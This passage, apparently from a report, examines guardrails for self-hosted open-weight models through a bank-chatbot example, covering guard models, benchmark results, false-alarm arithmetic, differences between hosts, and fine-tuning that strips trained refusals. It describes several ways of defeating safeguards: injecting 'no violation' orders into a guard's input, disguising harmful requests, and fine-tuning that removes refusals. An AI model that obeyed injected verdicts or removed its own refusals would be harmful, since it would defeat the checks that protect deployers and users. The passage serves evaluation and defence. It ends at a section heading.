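The newer models also need far more hardware than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 20 such GPUs. K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Ergo's smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, and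 would fill about eight GPUs. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily organisations could initially run Ergo themselves, because Amazon had tuned it for its own chips. The bank has little reason to take on these larger models for a chatbot that answers questions about savings accounts, so the rest of this example uses gpt-oss-120b.

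### From a written policy to a verdict

In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A traditional classifier is not given the rules behind the labels, so someone has to retrain it if the rules change. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the rules as input with every message, so a deployer can change a rule by editing a document.

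The deployer's first job is to write that document. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and short examples of borderline cases. A compliance officer at the bank might define investment advice as any suggestion that a particular customer should buy, hold or sell an investment. "A share fund would suit you" would go under violations. "A share fund pools money from many investors" and instructions for closing a share fund would go under permitted answers.

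Early tests suggested that the best length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but OpenAI warns that a long policy may confuse it. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which may be difficult for compliance officers, who have good reasons for using them. OpenAI suggests that the policy refer unclear cases to a person.

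The bank's program then sends the guard model the policy as the system message and the chatbot's answer as the user message. The guard model applies the policy at low, medium or high reasoning effort and returns a verdict in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single digit, a digit with the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a sentence or two of explanation. OpenAI recommends asking for the explanation because the model then reasons more carefully. The verdict has no effect by itself, so the bank's program has to read it and, if the answer breaks the policy, replace the answer with something like "I can't advise on investments, but I can book you an appointment."

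The explanation helps an engineer understand why the guard blocked a harmless answer, but it is weaker as evidence for an auditor. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cautions that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. The bank should record the policy, the text and the verdict, and treat the reasoning as a hint.

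A customer might also try to give the guard model instructions, for instance by ending a message with an order to return "no violation". OpenAI found that the guard models tended to be worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models at following higher-ranking instructions. It ran those tests in a chat setting, so the results may not apply to classification, but the bank should still test this attack before customers use the system.

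### Other guards and the software around them

The user guide names Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and RoGuard as a different kind of guard model, with built-in definitions of what is unsafe. They suit an organisation that wants to block the usual harms and accepts the developer's definitions. The bank could use one to block abusive messages, after checking the model's licence and memory needs, but would still need another safeguard for investment advice, which is safe by most definitions.

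A classifier the bank trained itself could cover investment advice and would be faster and cheaper to run than gpt-oss-safeguard. It might also be more accurate, because OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples outperform its guard models. The bank has no such examples for a new chatbot, so it could reasonably start with a written policy, collect the cases its staff review, and train a classifier on them a year or so later.

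Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard have the same Apache 2.0 licence and usage policy as the gpt-oss models. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller one has the same design as gpt-oss-20b, which can run in as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI recommends the smaller one where speed matters.

Open guardrail frameworks save deployers some of the programming. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that takes a written policy, adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and converts the reply into a standard result for the calling program. ROOST's Osprey is an open-source rules engine for larger operations. It applies simple rules first, such as keyword matches, and can call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases. It also logs which rule called the model and what the model returned. With either framework, the deployer must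 still arrange to run the guard model and decide what its policy should contain.

### The bank's build list

A self-run version of the chatbot needs roughly the following parts.

| Component | What the bank provides | Who does the work | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | gpt-oss-120b on an 80 GB GPU, with a spare | Infrastructure engineers | Security patches, tests of replacement models |
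| Access control | Customer sign-in, limits on the number of questions | Security engineers | Checks on suspicious accounts |
| Account-number mask | Pattern matching before text reaches the model | Application developers | New number formats |
| Input check | Guard model with a policy on abuse and attacks | Machine-learning engineers, compliance officers | New examples of attacks |
| System prompt | Instruction not to advise on investments | Application developers, compliance officers | Fresh tests after every model change |
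| Output check | Guard model with the investment policy, removal of reasoning text | Machine-learning engineers, compliance officers | Review of wrongly blocked and missed answers |
| Logs and monitoring | Masked records, alerts, people to read them | Compliance and fraud staff | Retention periods, sampling |
| Failure plan | A rule for missing verdicts, an off switch | Application and operations staff | Regular trials |

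Few of these jobs require rare skills. The account-number mask is a few lines of code, and the bank already has customer sign-in. Running a model on a GPU is more specialised, though a competent infrastructure team could learn it. More unusually, compliance officers and engineers have to work on the same policy document, because they can't know what each wording blocks until they test it on real questions.

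The University of California San Diego already offers its developers such a check. Triton AI's *Safety and security* gives a short Python program that sends a request to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a policy against asking for passwords or secret keys, then prints whether to block it. It advises developers to run the check before the main model, keep the policy under version control, log the decision without the sensitive text, and have a person review high-impact actions, all of which would suit the bank well. It also tells developers to define what happens when the verdict is invalid or missing. Microsoft and Google made that choice for their customers by letting requests through when a filter fails, but the bank can have its chatbot apologise and stop instead.

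The bank would probably buy or rent a second GPU for the guard, because the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a 20b guard together would almost fill an 80-gigabyte GPU and leave little room for conversations. The guard also has to process the policy with every check. At the 1,000 questions an hour in AWS's price example, customers' questions and the chatbot's answers come to about 425,000 tokens. Two checks per question, each with a 500-token policy, would add a million tokens of policy text. Servers can reuse much of the computation for an unchanged policy, so total computation would not triple, but checking would still account for a sizeable share of it. OpenAI reports that in some of its own launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

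The delay depends on the length of the guard's reasoning. If it wrote 200 tokens at 100 tokens a second, each check would take about two seconds. The input check can run while the main model generates its answer, as happens on Bedrock, and then adds almost no delay. The output check needs the complete answer, so the customer would see nothing until about two seconds after the model finished. OpenAI shortens such waits in two ways. It uses small, fast classifiers to select the messages that need a closer check, and it sometimes shows the user the output before the guard has finished, then intervenes if the guard finds a problem. The first method would suit the bank, because most questions about opening hours and lost cards need no investment check, but the second would not, because a customer can act on a recommendation as soon as they have read it.

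Upkeep is easy to underestimate. The operator of a managed service updates the filters, though customers may not notice. A downloaded guard stays the same until the bank replaces it. If OpenAI published a better version, or someone found a phrase that reliably fooled the old one, the bank could respond only if an employee was watching for such news.

### What the extra work buys

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues for taking this on because organisations can apply their own rules instead of OpenAI's, study the model that enforces them, and rely on a tool that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That permanence is useful to a bank that has spent months testing a guard and does not want it to change overnight. But OpenAI's model card lists the same property as a risk of gpt-oss, and a guard with a serious flaw could not be withdrawn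 either.

This freedom matters most when an organisation has unusual needs. The bank's fraud team, for example, wants a model to sort threatening letters, but Microsoft's filter would block the most explicit ones. With its own guard, the team could write a policy that permits threats in submitted evidence but blocks them in the model's output. The main model might still refuse to read the letters. The bank could fine-tune it to accept them, but this might weaken refusals the bank wants to keep. An organisation that serves teenagers could start with the ready-made gpt-oss-safeguard policies in the *Teen Safety Policy Pack* and edit them.

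The gain is smaller for the customer chatbot, because Bedrock's denied topics already let the bank describe a forbidden subject in its own words. The gpt-oss-safeguard model adds room for a full page of rules and examples, a written explanation of each verdict, and control over when the guard changes. These are useful to a regulated company, but I don't expect them alone to justify a team of engineers on call at night.

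### Open weights on a managed cloud

The bank can avoid most of the server work by renting a hosted open-weight model. AWS's *OpenAI* page for its European Sovereign Cloud lists both gpt-oss models and both gpt-oss-safeguard models on Bedrock. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the smaller safeguard model in the company's catalogue. On Bedrock, the bank could run gpt-oss-120b with a guardrail that masks account numbers and blocks investment advice, while AWS maintained the hardware and the filters. The bank would have to confirm that guardrails work with the model at the endpoint its program uses, or check the text through AWS's separate guardrail call.

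The bank could also combine the two approaches, using AWS's filter to mask account numbers and a hosted gpt-oss-safeguard to apply the written investment policy. Its engineers would still write the code that sends each answer to the safeguard model and acts on the result, but they would not have to manage GPUs.

Renting also makes the largest open-weight models practical to use. According to TrustList, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, with zero data retention. Zero retention would help the bank protect privacy, but its own logs would then probably be the only record of what the chatbot told customers.

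An open-weight model leaves the bank less dependent on AWS than a closed model on the same cloud would. If AWS stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, the bank could run the same weights on another cloud or on its own machines, without adjusting to a new model's behaviour. It could also take along a policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard, since the policy is a text file. But the bank would have to keep paying AWS to check its text or rebuild the filters elsewhere if it relied on a Bedrock guardrail, which cannot be moved.

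## What controlled tests show about added safeguards

A Singaporean test ran thirteen filters on the same texts, and two downloadable guard models scored higher than the filters of AWS, Microsoft and Google. Several filters did far worse in some languages than in others, but the best one scored about the same in all four languages tested. Researchers have compared the same open-weight model on different hosts, but mostly on quality rather than safety. The clearest results concern fine-tuning, which weakened the trained refusals of every open-weight model in a large 2026 study.

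### Thirteen filters on the same texts

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Many researchers combine precision and detection into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

A filter with 90% precision that detects half of the harmful texts scores 64 out of 100.

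Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used this score to compare five commercial filters with eight downloadable ones. Most of the team work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They assembled 1,341 texts in Singlish, everyday Singaporean English, and had a language model translate them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tested each product on its default settings. The table shows some of the results.

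| Filter | Type | F1, Chinese | F1, average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Downloadable | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Downloadable | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| Google's Model Armor | Commercial | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Commercial | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Downloadable | 54.2 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Commercial | 68.2 | 51.1 |
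| WildGuard 7B | Downloadable | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Commercial | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Bedrock's low average comes from the translations. It scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in both Chinese and Tamil. Chua and colleagues do not report which languages they configured it to handle, so these scores may reflect their settings more than the best Bedrock can do. Even so, a bank that copied those settings would have had almost no filter for its Tamil-speaking customers.

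The ranking is not entirely fair to the cloud companies. About a fifth of the Singlish texts came from an automated attack on five filters, including Bedrock's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's, but not Model Armor or either of the two leaders. gpt-oss-safeguard had another advantage, because the researchers gave it the benchmark's own definitions of harm as its policy. They could only roughly match the other filters' built-in categories to those definitions.

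Some categories had no good match. Microsoft has no category for "misconduct", which includes crime and was the largest group of harmful texts. Its filter scored 1.6 for illegal activity in Singlish. This is a gap for customers, but it reflects what Microsoft chose to look for more than how well its classifier works. gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 35.5, even when given the right definition.

The F1 scores are also a poor guide to false alarms. Chua and colleagues classed 76.6% of the texts as harmful, so a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, higher than any of the thirteen averages. They published no false-alarm rates.

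The labels are also open to dispute. Three language models voted on each text, after being checked against six human experts on 50 examples. The paper criticises filters for treating a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train track as a sign of suicide risk, since Singaporeans use it to express frustration. But the instructions to the voting models include almost the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. The Tamil results need extra caution because human reviewers rated those translations 2.5 out of 5 on average.

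Other results also suggest that some guard models perform worse outside English. WildGuard's developers had reported an average F1 of 86.1 on English tests, far above its 47.3 here. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports scores for guard models on a different set of answers in several languages. WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 and 46.8, while the largest Qwen3Guard model scored only about one point lower in Arabic. A high English score is therefore a poor guide for a bank whose customers write in other languages.

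The bank cannot tell from these tests how well a filter would catch investment advice. Llama Guard has a category for "specialised advice", but Chua and colleagues left it out because their benchmark has no equivalent.

### False alarms and disguised requests

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms as well as detection for ten open guard models and OpenAI's moderation service. It did not test any filter from AWS, Microsoft or Google. Its rules came from 17 regulatory documents, and the test covers 13 language settings.

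For each rule, a language model wrote a harmful request and then a harmless one that differed as little as possible. A harder set disguised the harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries and included harmless requests that mentioned dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons. The researchers also tested guards on deliberately borderline answers from models.

| Guard | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts blocked | Harmful answers caught |
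|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% | 49% |

Qwen3Guard, the leader in Singapore, caught only 4% of the disguised requests. Much of the difference is probably because Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B the relevant rule with each text, while the other guards relied on their own fixed definitions of harm. Those definitions leave out many things that local regulations forbid. They also leave out the investment advice that the bank bans, so these results favour a guard that accepts a written policy.

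Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard and trained it on data from the same process that produced the test data, so its figures should carry less weight. On six older test datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged an F1 of 71, while PolyGuard-Qwen, another downloadable guard, averaged 77.

The 27% false-alarm rate is high, but it applies to harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and few questions about lost cards do. The 44% detection rate for answers is more worrying, because the bank wants a guard mainly to check what its chatbot tells customers. The bank would have to test the guard on its own examples to find out whether real recommendations of share funds are easier to detect than these borderline answers.

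When the researchers added text designed to fool the guards, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 43% of disguised requests, down from 72%.

### What the vendors' figures measure

AWS advertises an 88% figure for Bedrock Guardrails but describes it in two ways. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* says the service detects harmful text and images with "up to 88% accuracy". AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, says the service helps customers block up to 88% of such content.

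These are different measures, because accuracy also counts correct decisions about harmless content. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate. The second wording describes a detection rate, and a filter can reach 100% on that by blocking everything. Neither page identifies the test data or gives a false-alarm rate, and "up to" suggests that 88% was the best result rather than a typical one. The 88% cannot be compared with Bedrock's F1 of 66.5 in Singlish, which is a different measure on different material.

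The product page also claims up to 99% accuracy for Automated Reasoning checks. That figure concerns recognising correct answers, not harmful ones.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with a stricter measure, which it calls multi-policy accuracy. It gave the model several policies at once and counted its answer for a text as correct only if it was right under every policy. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about 77% of the time. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model. It did slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public set of real users' questions to a chatbot. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard only with its own models, so customers can't use the results to choose between it and a cloud filter.

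### One million requests

A filter with good test scores can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and its filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 1%. Only 900 of the 10,890 requests it blocks are therefore harmful, or about 8%. On a test set like the Singaporean one, where 76.6% of texts are harmful, more than 99% of the texts the same filter blocked would be harmful.

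At 1,000 questions an hour, the bank's chatbot would reach a million in about six weeks. On these assumptions, the filter would wrongly block about 240 questions a day and correctly block about 22. Some of the wrongly blocked customers would complain or ring the call centre, but hardly anyone would report a harmful request that got through. The manager responsible for the chatbot would therefore see a strict filter's drawbacks every day but almost never see its benefit.

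An organisation could loosen the filter to reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose a looser setting detects 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Wrongful blocks would fall from 9,990 to 999, and about 38% of blocks would now be correct, but missed harmful requests would rise from 100 to 400. This may be a sensible trade-off for a bank that mainly worries about rude messages, but it would be a bad one for a service whose users might ask for help with a weapon.

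The bank could also keep the strict setting and have a slower guard model review the flagged requests, which make up only about 1% of traffic. Staff could check any that remained doubtful.

Small tests can't reliably measure false-alarm rates as low as the bank needs. For half of the blocks to be correct at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. The Singaporean set has only about 314 harmless texts in each language, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.3%. The bank's own traffic would be a better test, and AWS offers a monitoring mode in which a guardrail reports what it would have blocked but lets everything through. If the bank ran 10,000 ordinary questions through it and the true false-alarm rate was 1%, it would see 100 false alarms, give or take 20.

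Controlled tests also cannot show whether organisations set filters up, because researchers switch the filter on themselves. Bedrock's score of 66.5 in Singlish, for example, is for a guardrail that the researchers had created and called. If a filter caught 90% of harmful requests wherever it was switched on, but only half of deployers used it, it would catch 45% of harmful requests across all deployers, assuming they had similar traffic.

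### The same model on different hosts

*UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that work with both text and images, found no sign of a working safety filter in any of the open models it covered. The commercial services either blocked harmful requests before the model produced anything or used a model that declined them. The finding about open models applies only to how the researchers ran them, and a company hosting one could put its own filter in front of it.

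Many organisations use such a host because the hardware is expensive. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the smallest set-up in Moonshot AI's deployment guide for its Kimi K2 model needs 16 GPUs to run at full conversation length on the listed chips. Customers cannot see exactly what the host runs. The host may have quantised the weights (stored them with less numerical precision to save memory and money). It may also format conversations differently or add its own filter.

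Several studies have found differences between hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services checked deviated from the reference weights. *DiFR* (2025) compared several public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and also found substantial variation. It cautions that some of this variation may be harmless, because formatting the conversation differently also changes the output.

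Willison discusses similar findings for gpt-oss-120b, which scored differently on a mathematics test depending on the host. He writes that even when a host discloses how it has quantised a model, customers may not be able to predict how well the model will perform.

Developers have an interest in this too, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot published a tool that checks whether hosts of Kimi K2 handle tool calls correctly, after finding performance "inconsistent across API vendors". A tool call is a model's request to use another program, such as a search engine. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor, which compares a host's scores on mathematics and image questions with those of Moonshot's own service.

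*Token Arena* (2026) proposes a more general check. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to a host and to the developer's own service and compares the probabilities each assigns to possible next words. Identical results score 100. A host that scores at least 99.5 counts as faithful, and one that scores below 95 counts as quantised or modified.

All these checks measure quality or similarity, not safety. A host could score 100 on Token Arena's scale while running the model with no filter. A host that had changed the weights could score below 95 as a result, even if its version of the model still refused harmful requests as often as the original.

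Price and speed give customers a reason to move between hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a market with 29 listed hosts in late 2025. They calculated that choosing the best host for each request, instead of always using the developer's service, would cut the cost of one model by 37.8% and raise the speed of another by about 90%. The researchers work for a company that runs such a routing service, so they have an interest in these results. They did not measure the hosts' safeguards. If those differ, a customer who lets a router choose the host may get a different filter from one request to the next.

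The few studies that measured safety are small or concern closed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, reports a test in which the same model name gave different safety results on different routes. The post attributes the difference to the software around the model, which a check of the weights would have missed. But the test used only one model name, one routing service and a sample of 100. The post describes the result as proof that the problem exists, not an estimate of how common it is.

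Failure First's *Safety as a Paid Feature* compared free and paid versions of seven models. The free versions complied with more harmful requests in five of the seven pairs. If there were no real difference, this would still happen in five or more pairs about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

Research on closed models also suggests that the way users access a model affects how content is moderated. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the APIs and websites of Gemini and ChatGPT in how they moderated sensitive statements. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on questions about biological research. It attributes Anthropic's unusually frequent refusals mainly to the service around the models, because nearly all of those refusals carried the same reason code.

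*RefusalBench* also warns against treating refusals as a measure of safety. Half of the models sometimes gave partial answers to questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and a simple count of refusals misses those answers. A host that refuses more often may be less useful to biologists without being safer.

A model's refusals can vary even when the host stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four smaller open models on the same harmful questions repeatedly, changing only the settings that control randomness. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse was highly unstable for 6.7% to 12% of the questions. Testers who run each question only once per host could easily mistake this variation for a difference between hosts.

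If the bank moved gpt-oss-120b from Bedrock to a cheaper host, it should therefore repeat its safety tests there and ask each question several times. If the model refused 90 out of 100 harmful test questions on Bedrock, a difference of up to about eight refusals on the new host could easily be due to chance.

### Trained refusals after fine-tuning

Refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights remain wherever the model is hosted, but further training can weaken them. According to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. In outside tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps, and ordinary safety training only dozens. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large.

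*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data. A separate grader scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the replies complied and how specific and convincing they were. For each pairing of model and method, the researchers searched for the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth.

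Every model ended up with a worst score above 0.74. Five of the 21 models had special defences against tampering, but all five defences failed. The most effective one lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, a loss few organisations would accept. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Casper is an author of both this study and the review, so the two are not fully independent.

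The bank doesn't want to remove refusals, so harmless fine-tuning matters more to it. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though much less than malicious fine-tuning did. For one Llama 3 model, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. One of the defences reduced the 0.35 to 0.26 but left the 0.85 unchanged.

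Another defence worked well against a deliberately weakened attack, reducing one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but failed against the full version. Such defences may therefore be worth having against accidents and low-effort misuse, but a developer worried about determined attackers should not rely on them.

Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that these weaknesses may not be unique to open models. But when a cloud service offers fine-tuning, its operator can check the training data and the resulting model.

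Removing dangerous material before training has produced better results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Casper and colleagues describe this as promising but list several difficulties:

- The filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost of training, but it also removed many harmless documents.
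- Another team found that its version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss.
- A model that never learned a dangerous subject could still answer questions about it when a user supplied a textbook or scientific paper.
- Even thousands of steps of hostile training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear how much of an obstacle this resistance creates.

Few developers test for tampering before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning. For most others, deployers have no published figure for how long the model's refusals last under such fine-tuning.

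The bank can at least test for accidental damage. If it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on transcripts from its call centre, it could put the same harmful questions to the model before and after and compare the answers. The fine-tuning would not change a separate guard model, but there might be more harmful answers for the guard to catch. With a detection rate of 44%, it would miss more than half of them.

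## What measurements and surveys show about actual use

No published study appears to have measured how many organisations put a filter in front of their AI model, or whether the share differs between those using managed clouds and those running downloaded weights. Researchers have measured what developers write on model pages, how many altered models are on hubs and how many self-run servers strangers can reach. Surveys have covered companies' AI policies more than their filters. The evidence suggests that developers' safety terms often don't reach deployers, and that some self-run servers have very little protection. It does not establish that organisations running their own models add fewer safeguards than cloud customers do.

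### Safety information on model pages

A bank that downloads a model will probably check the model's page first to find out which safeguards it needs. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety-related words, using a list based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They also recorded whether each model had an acceptable use policy and a licence.

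Nearly all the models (99.6%) had a model card, 85% had an explicit licence, and 75.2% had safety information, but only 21.2% had a use policy.

The safety figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues call it the share of models with "safety-specific fields", but they describe a keyword search, so a card might count just for mentioning bias once. They also found that many safety sections give only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and don't explain what the developer tested. Such a warning wouldn't help the bank's engineers decide whether they need a jailbreak filter.

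The use-policy figure depends on how the researchers treated Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would raise the figure to about 40%. The lower figure is more useful to deployers, since someone who reads only the model card and licence would not learn that the Qwen policy exists.

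Developers had written use restrictions into the licence for 17.8% of the models. For another 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, the use policy was a separate document. Most models (61.4%) had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use the model for. A developer who publishes a use policy alongside such a licence gives deployers one document that restricts use and another that does not. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies were gaining share from unrestricted ones when weighted by downloads.

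Among the 500 models, popularity did not predict how much safety information a card contained, and the developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords, while Qwen's had few. But 500 models are a tiny part of the hub, which held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Two broader studies suggest that documentation is thinner elsewhere: *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covered models with more than 100 downloads, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which covered a larger set of language models.

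| Models examined | Share with a declared licence | Share with safety information |
|---|---|---|
| 500 most downloaded | 85% | 75% (at least a keyword) |
| About 98,000 with over 100 downloads | 73% | 10% (a safety risk assessment field) |
| About 317,000 language models | 40% | Not reported |

The fall from 75% to 10% is partly due to the method. The study of 98,000 models looked for information in specific fields and found no statement of intended use for any model. Many developers describe intended uses in ordinary prose, so the method must have missed many of these descriptions. The licence figures are easier to compare, and they also fall as the sample widens.

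Earlier audits had similar results. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a study of 32,111 model cards in which developers rarely filled in the limitations section, and another of 100 cards that usually gave technical details but mostly lacked safety information.

All of these studies measure what developers published, not what safeguards deployers added. A deployer may read a thorough model card and add nothing, or may build careful filters around a model that came with no safety information.

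### Licence terms that get lost

Licences are one of the few things researchers have traced from a model's page into the applications that use the model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", a traceable training dataset and a working use in a public GitHub project. This left 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

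The team then checked the files of the models with permissive licence labels. Such licences let people use and redistribute a model freely, but anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of these 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Of the applications, 74.2% had both for their own code. But among applications built on models that had both, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

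These are paperwork errors, and a developer who forgot a licence file may still have trained the model carefully. They are relevant because use policies and safety warnings reach deployers in much the same way. If applications rarely keep a notice that the licence requires, deployers may also rarely follow a recommendation to add a filter. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a missing notice, a missing filter can affect how a chatbot behaves, and customers may complain.

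*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, deals more directly with use restrictions. It examined licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped restrictive clauses from the model's licence. Some of these cases may be harmless, because a programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code and expect users to download the model separately under its original terms. But a company that read only the application's licence could easily miss a ban on some uses of the model.

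Both studies could follow only models and applications with enough public information. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a related licence study, notes that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, and that these models may follow better or worse licensing practices than the rest. None of this research covers private code, such as a bank's internal software.

### Models with their refusals removed

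Several teams have counted models whose trained refusals were deliberately removed. The largest recent count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies. Most of the rest were blends with other models. The total equals about 0.5% of the model repositories on the hub at the end of February.

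Other counts differ because the researchers used different definitions and search methods:

- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models.
- *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 repositories.
- Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reported over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

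These totals are all approximate. 10a Labs, for example, had a language model sort the repositories and did not check the model's accuracy against human judgements.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also reports an average of 15,461 downloads for each altered model, which implies about 179 million downloads in total. This total does not measure uses or users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate download figures, especially for small models. The figures can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

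Public code gives a better indication of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. The bank's fraud team might be classed as ambiguous if it used an altered model to sort threatening letters and added its own guard model. The use of an altered model shows that someone wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't prove that the organisation has no safeguards.

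Hubs appear to intervene in a minority of cases. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face had marked 16.5% of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences, a label that only warns visitors.

### Servers that anyone can reach

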